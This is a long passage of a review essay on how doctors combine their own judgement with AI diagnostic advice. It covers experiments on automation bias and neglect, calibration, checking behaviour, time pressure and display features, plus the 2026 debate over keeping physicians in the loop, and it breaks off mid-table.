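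A doctor who is right 65% of the time and feels about equally confident in every answer has no good way to decide when to overrule an 80% accurate classifier, so under the rule she should follow it every time. The dermatologists did not follow the software often enough. For every 100 images, they rejected about 15 corrections and made about 4 harmful switches, so the same people both under-relied and over-relied on it during the same task. Under-reliance caused more errors. Always following the software would have produced 10 harmful switches per 100 images, but it would still have been the most accurate of the simple policies. A low rate of harmful switches therefore does not prove good judgement, because a doctor can achieve it by ignoring the software.

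To some extent, the dermatologists considered the classifier's confidence, which averaged 63.3% in disagreements where they changed their diagnosis and 53.7% where they did not. They might have done even better by relying on it more.

Most of the dermatologists' switches (72%) were from benign to malignant. Maron and colleagues suggest that dermatologists change their minds more readily in that direction, which would make sense given the harm a missed melanoma can do. But the dermatologists had missed about 40% of the melanomas at first, so they had more chances to switch that way. If their errors were independent of the algorithm's, the accuracy figures suggest that the dermatologist would have said benign and the algorithm malignant in about 60% of the disagreements. With so few dermatologists, the difference between 60% and 72% may be due to chance.

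After the classifier disagreed with them, the dermatologists' confidence fell to about the same level whether they had been right at first (47.9%) or wrong (46.0%). When the classifier agreed with a wrong diagnosis, their confidence rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. This rise follows from Bayes' rule, because the dermatologists and the classifier were right in 55 of every 63 cases in which they agreed, and the dermatologists could not tell those cases from the other eight.

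The main weakness is the small sample. Each dermatologist had only about ten images on which they were right and the classifier was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for switching runs from 23% to 56% when the classifier was wrong and from 33% to 58% when it was right, so the dermatologists may have had no ability to tell good advice from bad, or a fair amount. All 12 were co-authors of the paper, and they judged images without a patient's age or history. Maron and colleagues expected the classifier to do less well on images from elsewhere, which would weaken the case for always following it in a clinic.

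### How radiologists combine two readings

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that first appeared in 2023, reports a much larger experiment on whether doctors update as Bayes' rule requires. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an AI system's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

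Most of the radiologists read each patient only once. The other 68 read the same patients with and without the AI system, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's probability changed. One group of these radiologists waited at least two weeks between readings, to let memories fade, and the other gave their own reading first and then saw the AI prediction.

Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close each answer was to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI system, which had learned from 224,316 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the system's would have been more accurate still.

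The radiologists did not come near that ideal. Seeing the AI predictions brought their probabilities 18.3% closer to the system's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history did help, reducing their distance from the specialists' opinion by 4.0%. Despite having no average effect, the AI predictions made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure and less accurate when they had been confident that a patient did not have the abnormality. The predictions also improved accuracy when the system was confident that the abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the system's probability was in the middle of the range.

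Someone who follows Bayes' rule and knows how good the system is should never do worse on average with more information, because she can give useless information no weight. The losses therefore imply that the radiologists were combining the readings wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule in which the two sources can have different weights:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(doctor's own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction)

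The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI prediction if the disease is present, divided by its probability if the disease is absent. Somebody who applies Bayes' rule correctly gives a weight of 1 to both this ratio and their own odds. In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave their own odds a weight of 0.88 and the AI prediction a weight of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the prediction "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

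The figures below show how much those weights matter for the mole, assuming contrary advice from software that is 80% accurate. They are illustrative because the GP is not a radiologist and the radiologists saw probabilities rather than a yes or no.

| Doctor's confidence before the advice | After the advice, by Bayes' rule | After the advice, with the radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23% | 45% |
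| 70% | 37% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 69% | 83% |

By Bayes' rule, a doctor should switch to the software's diagnosis whenever she is less than 80% sure of her own. With the radiologists' weights, she would switch only if she were less than about 60% sure. She would still make the right choice when very unsure, but between 60% and 80% she would keep her own diagnosis even though the software's was more likely to be right.

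Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm done by the predictions to a mistake they call "signal dependence neglect". The radiologists behaved as though the system's prediction were wholly new evidence, but it was based on the same X-ray they had read, so they had already counted part of what it contributed. Underweighting the prediction does not explain the harm. A radiologist who gave her own reading full weight and the system too little would move in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever she changed her decision, Bayes' rule would have recommended the same change.

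A doctor can revise her estimate in the wrong direction if she treats the system's estimate as independent of her own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in ten has a certain abnormality, and that a radiologist sees strong signs of it and puts the chance at 70%, while the system puts it at 30%. The system's estimate ought to make her less sure, because it was based on the same strong signs and was still only 30%. If she overlooks this, she may become more sure, because 30% is three times the usual rate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the system's was between 20% and 60%, although by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them.

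Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this neglect would lead radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, seeing the AI prediction moved their probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, the neglect would lead them in the right direction without overshooting, and their probabilities moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it would lead them in the right direction but perhaps too far, and their probabilities moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by how common they were, these effects nearly cancel, so the average hardly moved.

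Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the system was confident that an abnormality was absent. This does not fit the explanation that they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis, which would lead them to let the system raise their suspicions but never lower them. They may have reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the system works, and Agarwal and colleagues leave that possibility open. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the weights describe the radiologists as a group. Individuals varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI predictions.

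The dermatologists' accuracy rose by more than eight points when they used their classifier, while the radiologists' did not improve, though both groups gave the advice too little weight. This is probably partly due to the size of the accuracy gap between the doctors and the algorithm. The classifier was 17 points more accurate than the dermatologists, so even imperfect use of its advice improved their accuracy.

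### How well doctors know when they are right

Both experiments raise the question of whether doctors' confidence is good enough to use in the rule. Their confidence must be calibrated, and also higher when they are right than when they are wrong. A dermatologist who is right 65% of the time and says "65% sure" about every image is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence cannot help her decide which diagnoses to defend.

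The link between confidence and accuracy is often weak. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the correlation between the two averaged 0.166 across 11 radiologists and an AI model working separately, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. It rose to 0.333 when the radiologists and the model each had the other's support. When the model worked alone, its confidence was 10 out of 10, the maximum, for every wrong answer, so it would not have warned a doctor of the model's errors. The dermatologists' classifier, by contrast, was much less confident when it was wrong.

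Better calibration may also help doctors benefit from advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, this time using 15 findings on each X-ray. The radiologists' answers, scored as yes-or-no diagnoses, were 90.09% accurate without the AI predictions and 90.61% accurate with them. Martin measured calibration as the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and accuracy without AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with about half a percentage point of extra improvement, roughly as much as the average gain.

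This fits the rule, since a doctor who knows how often she is right can better judge when a system is likely to be more accurate than she is. It also helps explain why earlier analyses of the same data found no reliable way to predict who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists have more to gain, but accuracy alone was not quite a significant predictor of benefit (p = 0.052). It became a stronger predictor once Martin accounted for calibration.

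However, the association was weaker and no longer significant when Martin used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy separately at ten levels of confidence. His main measure also has the limitation illustrated by the dermatologist who always says "65% sure", because a radiologist can score well on it without being any surer of her correct answers than of her wrong ones. Martin also stresses that these are associations, so they do not show that training doctors to be better calibrated would make them use advice better.

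Calibration would not solve everything either, because a doctor who knows exactly how often she is right can still count the same evidence twice. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their main analysis after correcting the radiologists' probabilities for miscalibration, they found the same pattern of gains and losses.

### Dividing cases between doctor and machine

If doctors are bad at combining their own reading with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out what would happen if the AI's prediction determined who handled each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They counted the harm from mistakes and about $10 per patient for the radiologist's time. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

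Showing the system's prediction to a radiologist was rarely the best arrangement. When the system gave an abnormality a very low probability, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When the probability was intermediate, radiologists who couldn't see the prediction did better than both the system alone and radiologists who could. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions.

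The share of cases that should go to a person depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the system would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost a very large amount, people would decide about half the cases, mostly without AI help. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, far more cases would go to a radiologist working with the system, except when a miss cost very little. Even at $10,000 per miss, the system would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision. The argument for keeping radiologists and the system separate therefore depends on how radiologists behaved in this experiment, and training might weaken it.

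The calculation treats one abnormality at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would work the same way if they knew they were receiving only the cases the system found difficult. Agarwal and colleagues raise both problems and say their result may not carry over to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. A system that explains its reasoning or answers questions might be easier or harder to combine with a doctor's own judgement.

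Leaving the confident cases to software also works only if the software's confidence is reliable, and the brain tumour model was most confident whenever it was wrong. A hospital would need to check that reliability for its own patients before removing the doctor.

### The 2026 dispute over keeping doctors involved

In 2026 this became a public argument among American doctors. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla published an essay on autonomous AI and the future of physicians in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. According to Prasad's *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the essay's central claim is that AI will make some and perhaps many medical decisions better than most doctors, and that a doctor working with AI is, or will be, worse than AI alone. Prasad thinks it entirely possible that doctors will override AI and make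 the outcome worse. He also notes that Emanuel and his co-writers profit from AI companies, though he thinks this is common among *JAMA* contributors.

A doctor who overrules a system corrects some of its errors but also replaces some of its correct answers with wrong ones. For every 100 images, the 12 dermatologists corrected about 6 errors and introduced about 15, so they were about 8 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone. To break even when they disagreed with the classifier, they would have had to keep their correct answers at 2.7 times the rate they kept their wrong ones, but they kept 61% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones.

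Deciding when to overrule a classifier becomes harder as classifiers improve. Suppose the dermatologists stayed as they were but the classifier became 95% accurate, with errors independent of theirs. Of every 100 images, it would be wrong on only about 3 that they had right, and right on about 33 that they had wrong. If they kept overruling it at the same rates, their final accuracy would be about 79%, up from 65% without it but 16 percentage points below the classifier alone. Just to match the classifier, they would have to be about ten times as likely to keep a correct diagnosis as a wrong one when it disagreed with them.

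But doctors would probably not keep overruling a better system at the same rates. The rule requires them to defer more as the system's accuracy rises, and people tend to give more weight to advice they believe is accurate. The example also leaves out anything the doctor knows and the system does not. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and that radiologists beat the system when its predictions were uncertain. Their results support the *JAMA* claim for some cases and contradict it for others.

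The AMA has taken the opposite position on the doctor's role. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, separates AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. In August the association also issued a framework in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care and that humans stay in the loop, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). The AMA's position concerns who should be responsible for patients, which accuracy figures alone cannot settle. A society might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to have a person answer for the decision, but it would need to know how large the loss is.

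Other critics object to the evidence. In a Blaze Media opinion column, *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), a doctor of internal medicine argues that the essay relies largely on small observational studies, simulated cases and meta-analyses. The columnist lists five tasks at which the essay rates AI as superior: drawing out relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. The columnist objects that none of the studies was a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial that measured serious clinical outcomes. Requiring double-blinding is unreasonable, because a doctor cannot be blind to advice that she is supposed to read. But the demand for randomised comparisons and real patient outcomes is fair, and the experiments with dermatologists and radiologists do not meet it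 either.

Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the patient's problem, a skill many doctors had thought would remain human. But he thinks they are too optimistic about technology because they give too little attention to what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment, and to how much patients will continue to value it.

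Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reported that doctors objected when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said at the end of September that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". To decide whether to change her diagnosis when a system disagrees with it, a doctor needs to know, rather than how well informed the system is, how often it is right about patients like this one and how often she is.

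## Why doctors fail to catch wrong advice

A doctor who knows how often she and the software are each right can choose sensibly on average, but she will still follow some wrong advice. To do better, she has to recognise when a particular piece of advice is wrong. She has to notice that it conflicts with her own reading, decide whether to doubt herself or the software, look at the evidence again and settle on an answer, and she can go wrong at any of these steps.

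The most detailed account of these steps comes from physicians who spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues recruited 47 novices for *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, all of them medical students or physicians with up to a year of clinical experience. Each novice looked at lung scans of three patients and decided whether each patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They had only the scan for the first patient, but for the other two they also saw a table of lung measurements and a recommendation, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers told the novices that the recommendations came from a system that was 90% accurate, but had made them up. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so every novice had enough information to catch the wrong recommendation.

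The novices were right 77% of the time with the scan alone, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The fall from 77% to 55% may understate the harm, because the measurements that came with the wrong advice should have made the diagnosis easier.

### Conflicts that doctors never notice

Three novices did not see the wrong recommendation. Judging by what the other 44 said aloud, 36 first leaned towards the correct diagnosis and eight towards the wrong one. Twenty of the 44 finally gave the wrong diagnosis. If those 20 included all eight who had first leaned the wrong way, the other 12 switched from the correct diagnosis to the wrong one. That would be a third of the 36 who began with the correct diagnosis, about the same as the estimate for Goddard's GPs.

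The other eight had no disagreement to resolve, because the advice matched their own wrong reading. This is false confirmation, which Jussupow and colleagues call the worst case. If the GP examining the mole wrongly thinks it is benign and the software agrees, she has no reason to look again. The dermatologists in Maron's study grew more confident in such errors and almost never corrected them.

False confirmation can happen when a doctor and a system independently make the same mistake, or when the doctor unknowingly adopts the system's mistake. One novice saw the recommendation "COPD" for a healthy patient before studying the scan. The novice remarked that the base of the lungs looked fairly normal and that there was much less abnormal tissue than in the previous patient, but still diagnosed a less acute case of COPD. Nobody can tell how many of the eight adopted the system's mistake, because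 they did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

A doctor who commits to a reading before seeing the advice should be less likely to base it on the advice. To test this, the researchers showed 21 more novices the scan and measurements before the recommendation. Fewer of them based their reading on the advice, but many more dismissed contrary advice without considering it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the first group's, so there is no sign that changing the order helped overall, although the group was small.

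The researchers also tested 12 radiologists who averaged about nine years' experience, and none of them based a reading on the advice. Their experience may explain this, but eight of the 12 saw the recommendation only after the other information, which made it harder to copy.

### Doubting oneself or the system

A physician who notices that the system disagrees with her may choose between the two diagnoses without rechecking the patient's data. Instead, she compares her own skill at this kind of diagnosis with the system's and follows whichever she trusts more. One novice correctly diagnosed a patient with COPD, then saw that the system recommended "no COPD". She said she was no expert on the disease and would ask one in a clinic, but since she had to answer, she chose "no COPD". Afterwards she described her uncertainty as "who's right now, me or the tool?"

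Her reasoning was understandable, since she was unsure and the researchers had described the system as 90% accurate. But the measurements on the screen supported her first answer, and she did not go back to them. About half of the novices who deferred in this way said they would have liked a human expert's opinion, which the experiment did not allow. In a hospital, where they could ask for one, some of them might have found the mistake.

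Other physicians dismissed the advice. When the system recommended "no COPD", one said he would still call it COPD and gave no reason. The radiologists did this more often than the novices. Ten of the 12 radiologists were right with no advice, ten with correct advice and eight with wrong advice. With so few people, the difference of two could be due to chance, but Jussupow and colleagues cite an earlier study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

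### Looking at the evidence again

Physicians who could not decide based on their beliefs alone went back to the data, and the result depended largely on what they looked for there. The table shows how physicians dealt with advice that contradicted them, including the two ways that involved no further checking.

| What the physician did | Result if the advice was wrong | Result if the advice was right |
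|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the advice | Kept the correct diagnosis | Kept the error |
| Trusted the system more than herself | Harmful switch | Helpful switch |
| Rechecked only the reasons for her own diagnosis | Kept the correct diagnosis | Kept the error |
| Looked for evidence that the system was right | Harmful switch | Helpful switch |
| Looked for a fault that would explain the advice | Kept the correct diagnosis | Kept the error |
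| Checked both diagnoses against the data | Usually correct | Usually correct |

A physician can therefore put effort into checking and still find only support for a decision she has half made. One novice had noted several signs of COPD when he saw the system's recommendation, "no COPD". He looked again, found a measurement that was higher than in a healthy person, and decided that instead of COPD the patient had emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies it. That let him explain the abnormal scan while agreeing with the system. The experienced radiologists made this kind of compromise more often than the novices.

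Doctors who looked for a fault in the system did better when the advice was wrong, but they reasoned no better. One wrongly decided that the scan had not displayed properly and that this had misled the software. She could have used the same explanation to dismiss correct advice just as easily.

Only the physicians who checked both diagnoses against the data usually did well whether the advice was right or wrong. However, the researchers had chosen clear cases in which everything except the wrong recommendation pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who looked at the evidence fairly was likely to find it. Real patients often have conflicting findings. Checking both diagnoses also takes more time, and Jussupow and colleagues accept that busy doctors may not be able to do it for every case.

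### How much people check

In that experiment, the evidence against the wrong advice was already on the screen, but more often a doctor has to look it up. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that the patient should not have, and the rest were safe. The software gave no alerts for three patients, warned about the harmful drug for another three, and for the last three missed the harmful drug and warned about a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them in a standard drug reference, which they could open from the alert itself.

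| Alerts | Scenarios in which students missed the harmful drug | Scenarios in which students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

A false alert resembles a disagreement case, because the software flagged a drug the student had just entered. The students accepted these alerts nearly two times out of three, although they had been told to check. They were also more likely to miss the harmful drug than when they had no software. Part of that increase may come from the study's design. Every list contained exactly one harmful drug, so a student who noticed this could stop looking as soon as an alert appeared.

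In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) went back to the same experiment to measure how much the students had checked. The students spent less time on the drug reference when the software was giving alerts. They were less likely to open it even when the software was wrong, according to the summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. They could not know that an alert was wrong until they had checked it. Students who spent less time on the reference made more errors of both kinds. This does not prove that more checking would have prevented errors, because the students who checked most may also have known most about drugs.

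Checking the drug reference helped some students override false alerts. They had to give a reason for each override, and many cited the reference, for example to say that it listed no such interaction. But students also overrode correct alerts and prescribed the harmful drug, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the drug.

People can also open the right information and still follow wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues describe experiments with automated control systems in which some people looked at everything they needed to see that the advice was wrong, and then followed it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and suspect that these people did not take in what they looked at. The novice who settled on emphysema suggests another explanation, because he did take in the abnormal measurement but interpreted it to fit the advice. A record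 of which pages a doctor opened would not distinguish these two errors, since it would show that the doctor had checked in both cases.

### Is overload to blame?

A common explanation is that doctors fail to check advice because they have too much to think about. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* gives a version of this explanation, in which people become less certain when a task strains their working memory, and so rely more on the machine. On this view, a doctor with fewer patients and interruptions would catch more wrong advice.

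The prescribing experiment did not support this. The students worked on short cases with three drugs and long ones with eight, and the researchers interrupted some of the short cases with a dose calculation. Neither the longer cases nor the interruptions led to more errors when the alerts were wrong. The test was fairly weak, though. Without alerts, the students missed the harmful drug in 46% of the short cases and 48% of the long ones, so the long cases may not have been much harder. The interruptions may not have disrupted the students much either, because half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen and showed them where they had stopped.

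Overload is harder to reconcile with Lyell and colleagues' finding that students who missed harmful drugs had a significantly lower cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) than students who caught them. If overload were the cause, their load should have been higher. More likely, they did too little work, perhaps because they had left the job of finding errors to the software. Catching an error may also have raised the load of the other students, since looking up a drug and comparing it with the patient's history takes effort.

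The participants were students without real patients or other ward duties, so overload may still matter in hospitals. A shortage of time may also affect doctors differently from a complicated case, because a doctor can spend longer on a complicated case but has to stop checking when time runs out.

### Time pressure and anchoring

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. The experts first made their estimates alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images each time.

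On average, the AI system made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without the countdown, their estimates were 13.6 percentage points from the reference value when they worked alone and 11.7 points away when they used the system. With the countdown, the errors were 15.3 and 12.2 points.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted right and wrong answers. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, because one type of genetic test requires at least that share of tumour cells. Among 560 estimates made with the system, 29 switched from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The experts could become more accurate on average and still make more harmful switches than helpful ones, because most improvements do not cross the 25% line. If the true value is 60%, an expert who moves from 80% to 65% removes most of the error but stays on the same side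 of the line. An expert who moves from a correct 27% to 23% makes only a small error, but it could lead a laboratory to reject a usable sample.

The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all the estimates. Like Goddard's 5.2%, this percentage is based on a total that includes many cases in which no such switch was possible. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the reference value compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely within each group.

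There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the system's estimates under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information, such as a number on a screen, to influence a later judgement. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the system's. Under the countdown, the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, while the weight on the system's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate measure of reliance on the system also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017).

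These weights are far above the 0.1 that Küper found among dermatologists, partly because the studies were designed differently. Küper's dermatologists moved a slider they had set moments before. The pathology experts made a new estimate after two weeks, when they had probably forgotten the first, and no group made a second estimate without the system. Even without seeing the system's estimates, the experts would have tended to give high second estimates where the system's were high, because both depend on the same tissue. Seeing the system's estimates may therefore not explain some of the 0.41.

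The separate measure of reliance has a similar problem, because it ignores the direction of a change. An expert who first says 30%, sees the system's estimate of 40% and then says 25% has moved away from the advice, but scores 0.25, the same as one who moves a quarter of the way towards it. Changes of mind that have nothing to do with the system therefore count as reliance. Comparing estimates made with and without the countdown is safer than using either level alone, although hurried estimates may also vary more.

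Moving towards the system's number can be reasonable, because someone with two independent estimates of similar quality should give each about half the weight. The experts gave the system's estimate less weight when it was further from the truth than their own, but they still moved towards it and so took on part of its error. Unlike a doctor choosing between "benign" and "malignant", they could do this without feeling that they had changed their minds.

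More experienced experts relied on the system less. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up the study's four-level experience scale, so the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between experts with under five years' experience and those with over 15, though only two of the 28 experts were in the least experienced group. Experts who were more confident in their first estimate also relied on the system slightly less. Their score fell by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, but this result was only borderline significant.

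### How advice changes confidence

Higher confidence in the final answer, by contrast, went with more reliance. For each extra point of confidence after seeing the system's estimate, the experts' reliance score was 0.08 higher. Their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the system. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by AI support may follow it more. It seems at least as likely that following the system made the experts confident, because an expert who adopts its number then agrees with it.

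A doctor's confidence helps catch wrong advice only if it falls when the advice is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that it did. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, each participant had software that underlined sentences matching the diagnostic criteria and suggested whether the child had autism.

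Participants were right in 62.5% of the 32 decisions where the software's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% of the ten where it was wrong. Their confidence, on a scale where 1 meant "confident" and 2 "very confident", averaged 1.31 with correct suggestions and 1.40 with wrong ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants were somewhat more confident with the software than without it (1.33 against 1.09), although they were right less often (57.1% against 66.7%). The rise in confidence is reported as significant in the study's discussion, but it just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.058).

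The trainees seemed to depend on the software most. They were right in 11 of 16 decisions when it was correct and in none of four when it was wrong. Those who had finished their medical training were right in nine of 16 when it was correct and four of six when it was wrong. This difference in pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends on ten decisions about two children. In one child's record, the researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Four of the six people who had the software misjudged that child's diagnosis, as did three of the six who did not. Most of them evidently missed or discounted the sentence, but the software may have had little to do with it, because only one more person got the diagnosis wrong with the software than without it.

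With electrocardiograms, Bond and colleagues (2018) found that wrong automated readings lowered readers' accuracy and confidence. The two findings may differ because some readers notice a conflict and others do not. In the COPD experiment, physicians were less confident when the advice contradicted them than when it agreed, whether or not it was correct. A physician who was right could therefore lose confidence as readily as one who was wrong. The clinicians in the autism study saw the software's suggestion while they were still forming a view, and many may never have felt any conflict with it.

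Confidence also varied with how physicians had dealt with the conflict. Jussupow and colleagues found the lowest average, 1.81, among those who had trusted the system more than themselves. The average was 3.30 among those who had checked both diagnoses and 3.34 among those who had explained the advice away with an imagined fault. A colleague who asked "Are you sure?" would probably identify a doctor who had deferred against her own judgement, because she would still have doubts. The question would be much less likely to identify a doctor whose mistake the software had repeated.

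## Effects of source labels, confidence scores and explanations

A doctor who does not recheck the patient's data may still judge the advice by how it appears on the screen. The display may show a source, a confidence percentage, a coloured area on the image or an explanation. Designers add these features to help doctors judge the advice, but the features can also make doctors accept more of it, whether it is right or wrong.

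Suppose GPs disagree with the software about 100 moles, and the software is right about 75 of them (these numbers are invented). If the GPs accept 40% of its advice, whether right or wrong, they make 30 helpful switches and 10 harmful ones. If an explanation raised both acceptance rates to 60%, they would make 45 helpful switches and 15 harmful ones. They would be right more often because the software usually is, but they would be no better at spotting its mistakes. If the explanation also helped them spot mistakes, they might accept 60% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong, making 45 helpful switches and 5 harmful ones.

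Only an experiment that includes wrong advice can distinguish these two kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the result cannot show whether explanations would have helped them notice a mistake.

### Advice from a person or a machine

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they believe it came from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight patients' X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others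 that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The descriptions credited both with expert-level accuracy. In fact, human experts had prepared all the advice and had made it wrong for two of each doctor's eight patients.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate under either label. The other doctors' ratings and accuracy did not differ significantly between the labels. A survey of the radiologists' opinions would therefore have suggested an aversion to algorithms that had no clear effect on their accuracy.

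The doctors' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right than on its label. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. Every doctor received exactly two pieces of wrong advice, so the published figures also show how often doctors accepted the wrong advice.

| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
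|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Accepted one (by subtraction) | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists thus accepted about half of the wrong advice, and the other doctors about 62%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a particular doctor is susceptible. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting any piece of wrong advice, about a quarter would accept both by chance, which is close to the 27.5% observed. The same calculation gives about 39% for the other doctors. None of the characteristics measured, such as years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted which doctors accepted both.

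The X-ray itself made more difference. Wrong advice was especially harmful when the doctor had to look behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. A doctor who doesn't know about these blind spots has little reason to doubt advice that also leaves out disease there.

The doctors gave no initial diagnosis and no group worked without advice, so some doctors who accepted wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. The scoring also overstated the doctors' accuracy, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor replaced it with another wrong one. Because they asked about confidence only after the advice, the experiment cannot show whether a label matters more to a doctor who starts out unsure.

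Both groups were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. Gaube and colleagues suggest that displaying the system's uncertainty could help when a diagnosis is wrong, because the doctor already has some doubt to act on.

### Heatmaps and percentages

Whether an unsure doctor should switch to the software's diagnosis depends on how likely the software is to be right. She could judge this in each case from a percentage shown beside each diagnosis, but only if the percentage were reliable. The classifier's confidence was partly reliable in Maron's study. Software that withholds its least certain predictions also needs a reliable measure of confidence.

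A heatmap colours the areas of an image that contributed most to the system's output, so that a reader can see whether the system used the right part. The reader has some reason to trust the result if the colour falls on a wrist bone with a visible crack, and to distrust it if the colour falls on the edge of the film.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested both kinds of feedback on 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some in Britain also report on them. Each participant judged whether three examinations, drawn at random from 21 of the arm and hand, showed an abnormality. They judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. After seeing all the images in an examination, they received the AI system's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

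The system had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Anyone who called every examination normal would have had the same score.

| Examinations | Accuracy with the image alone | With the heatmap | With the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
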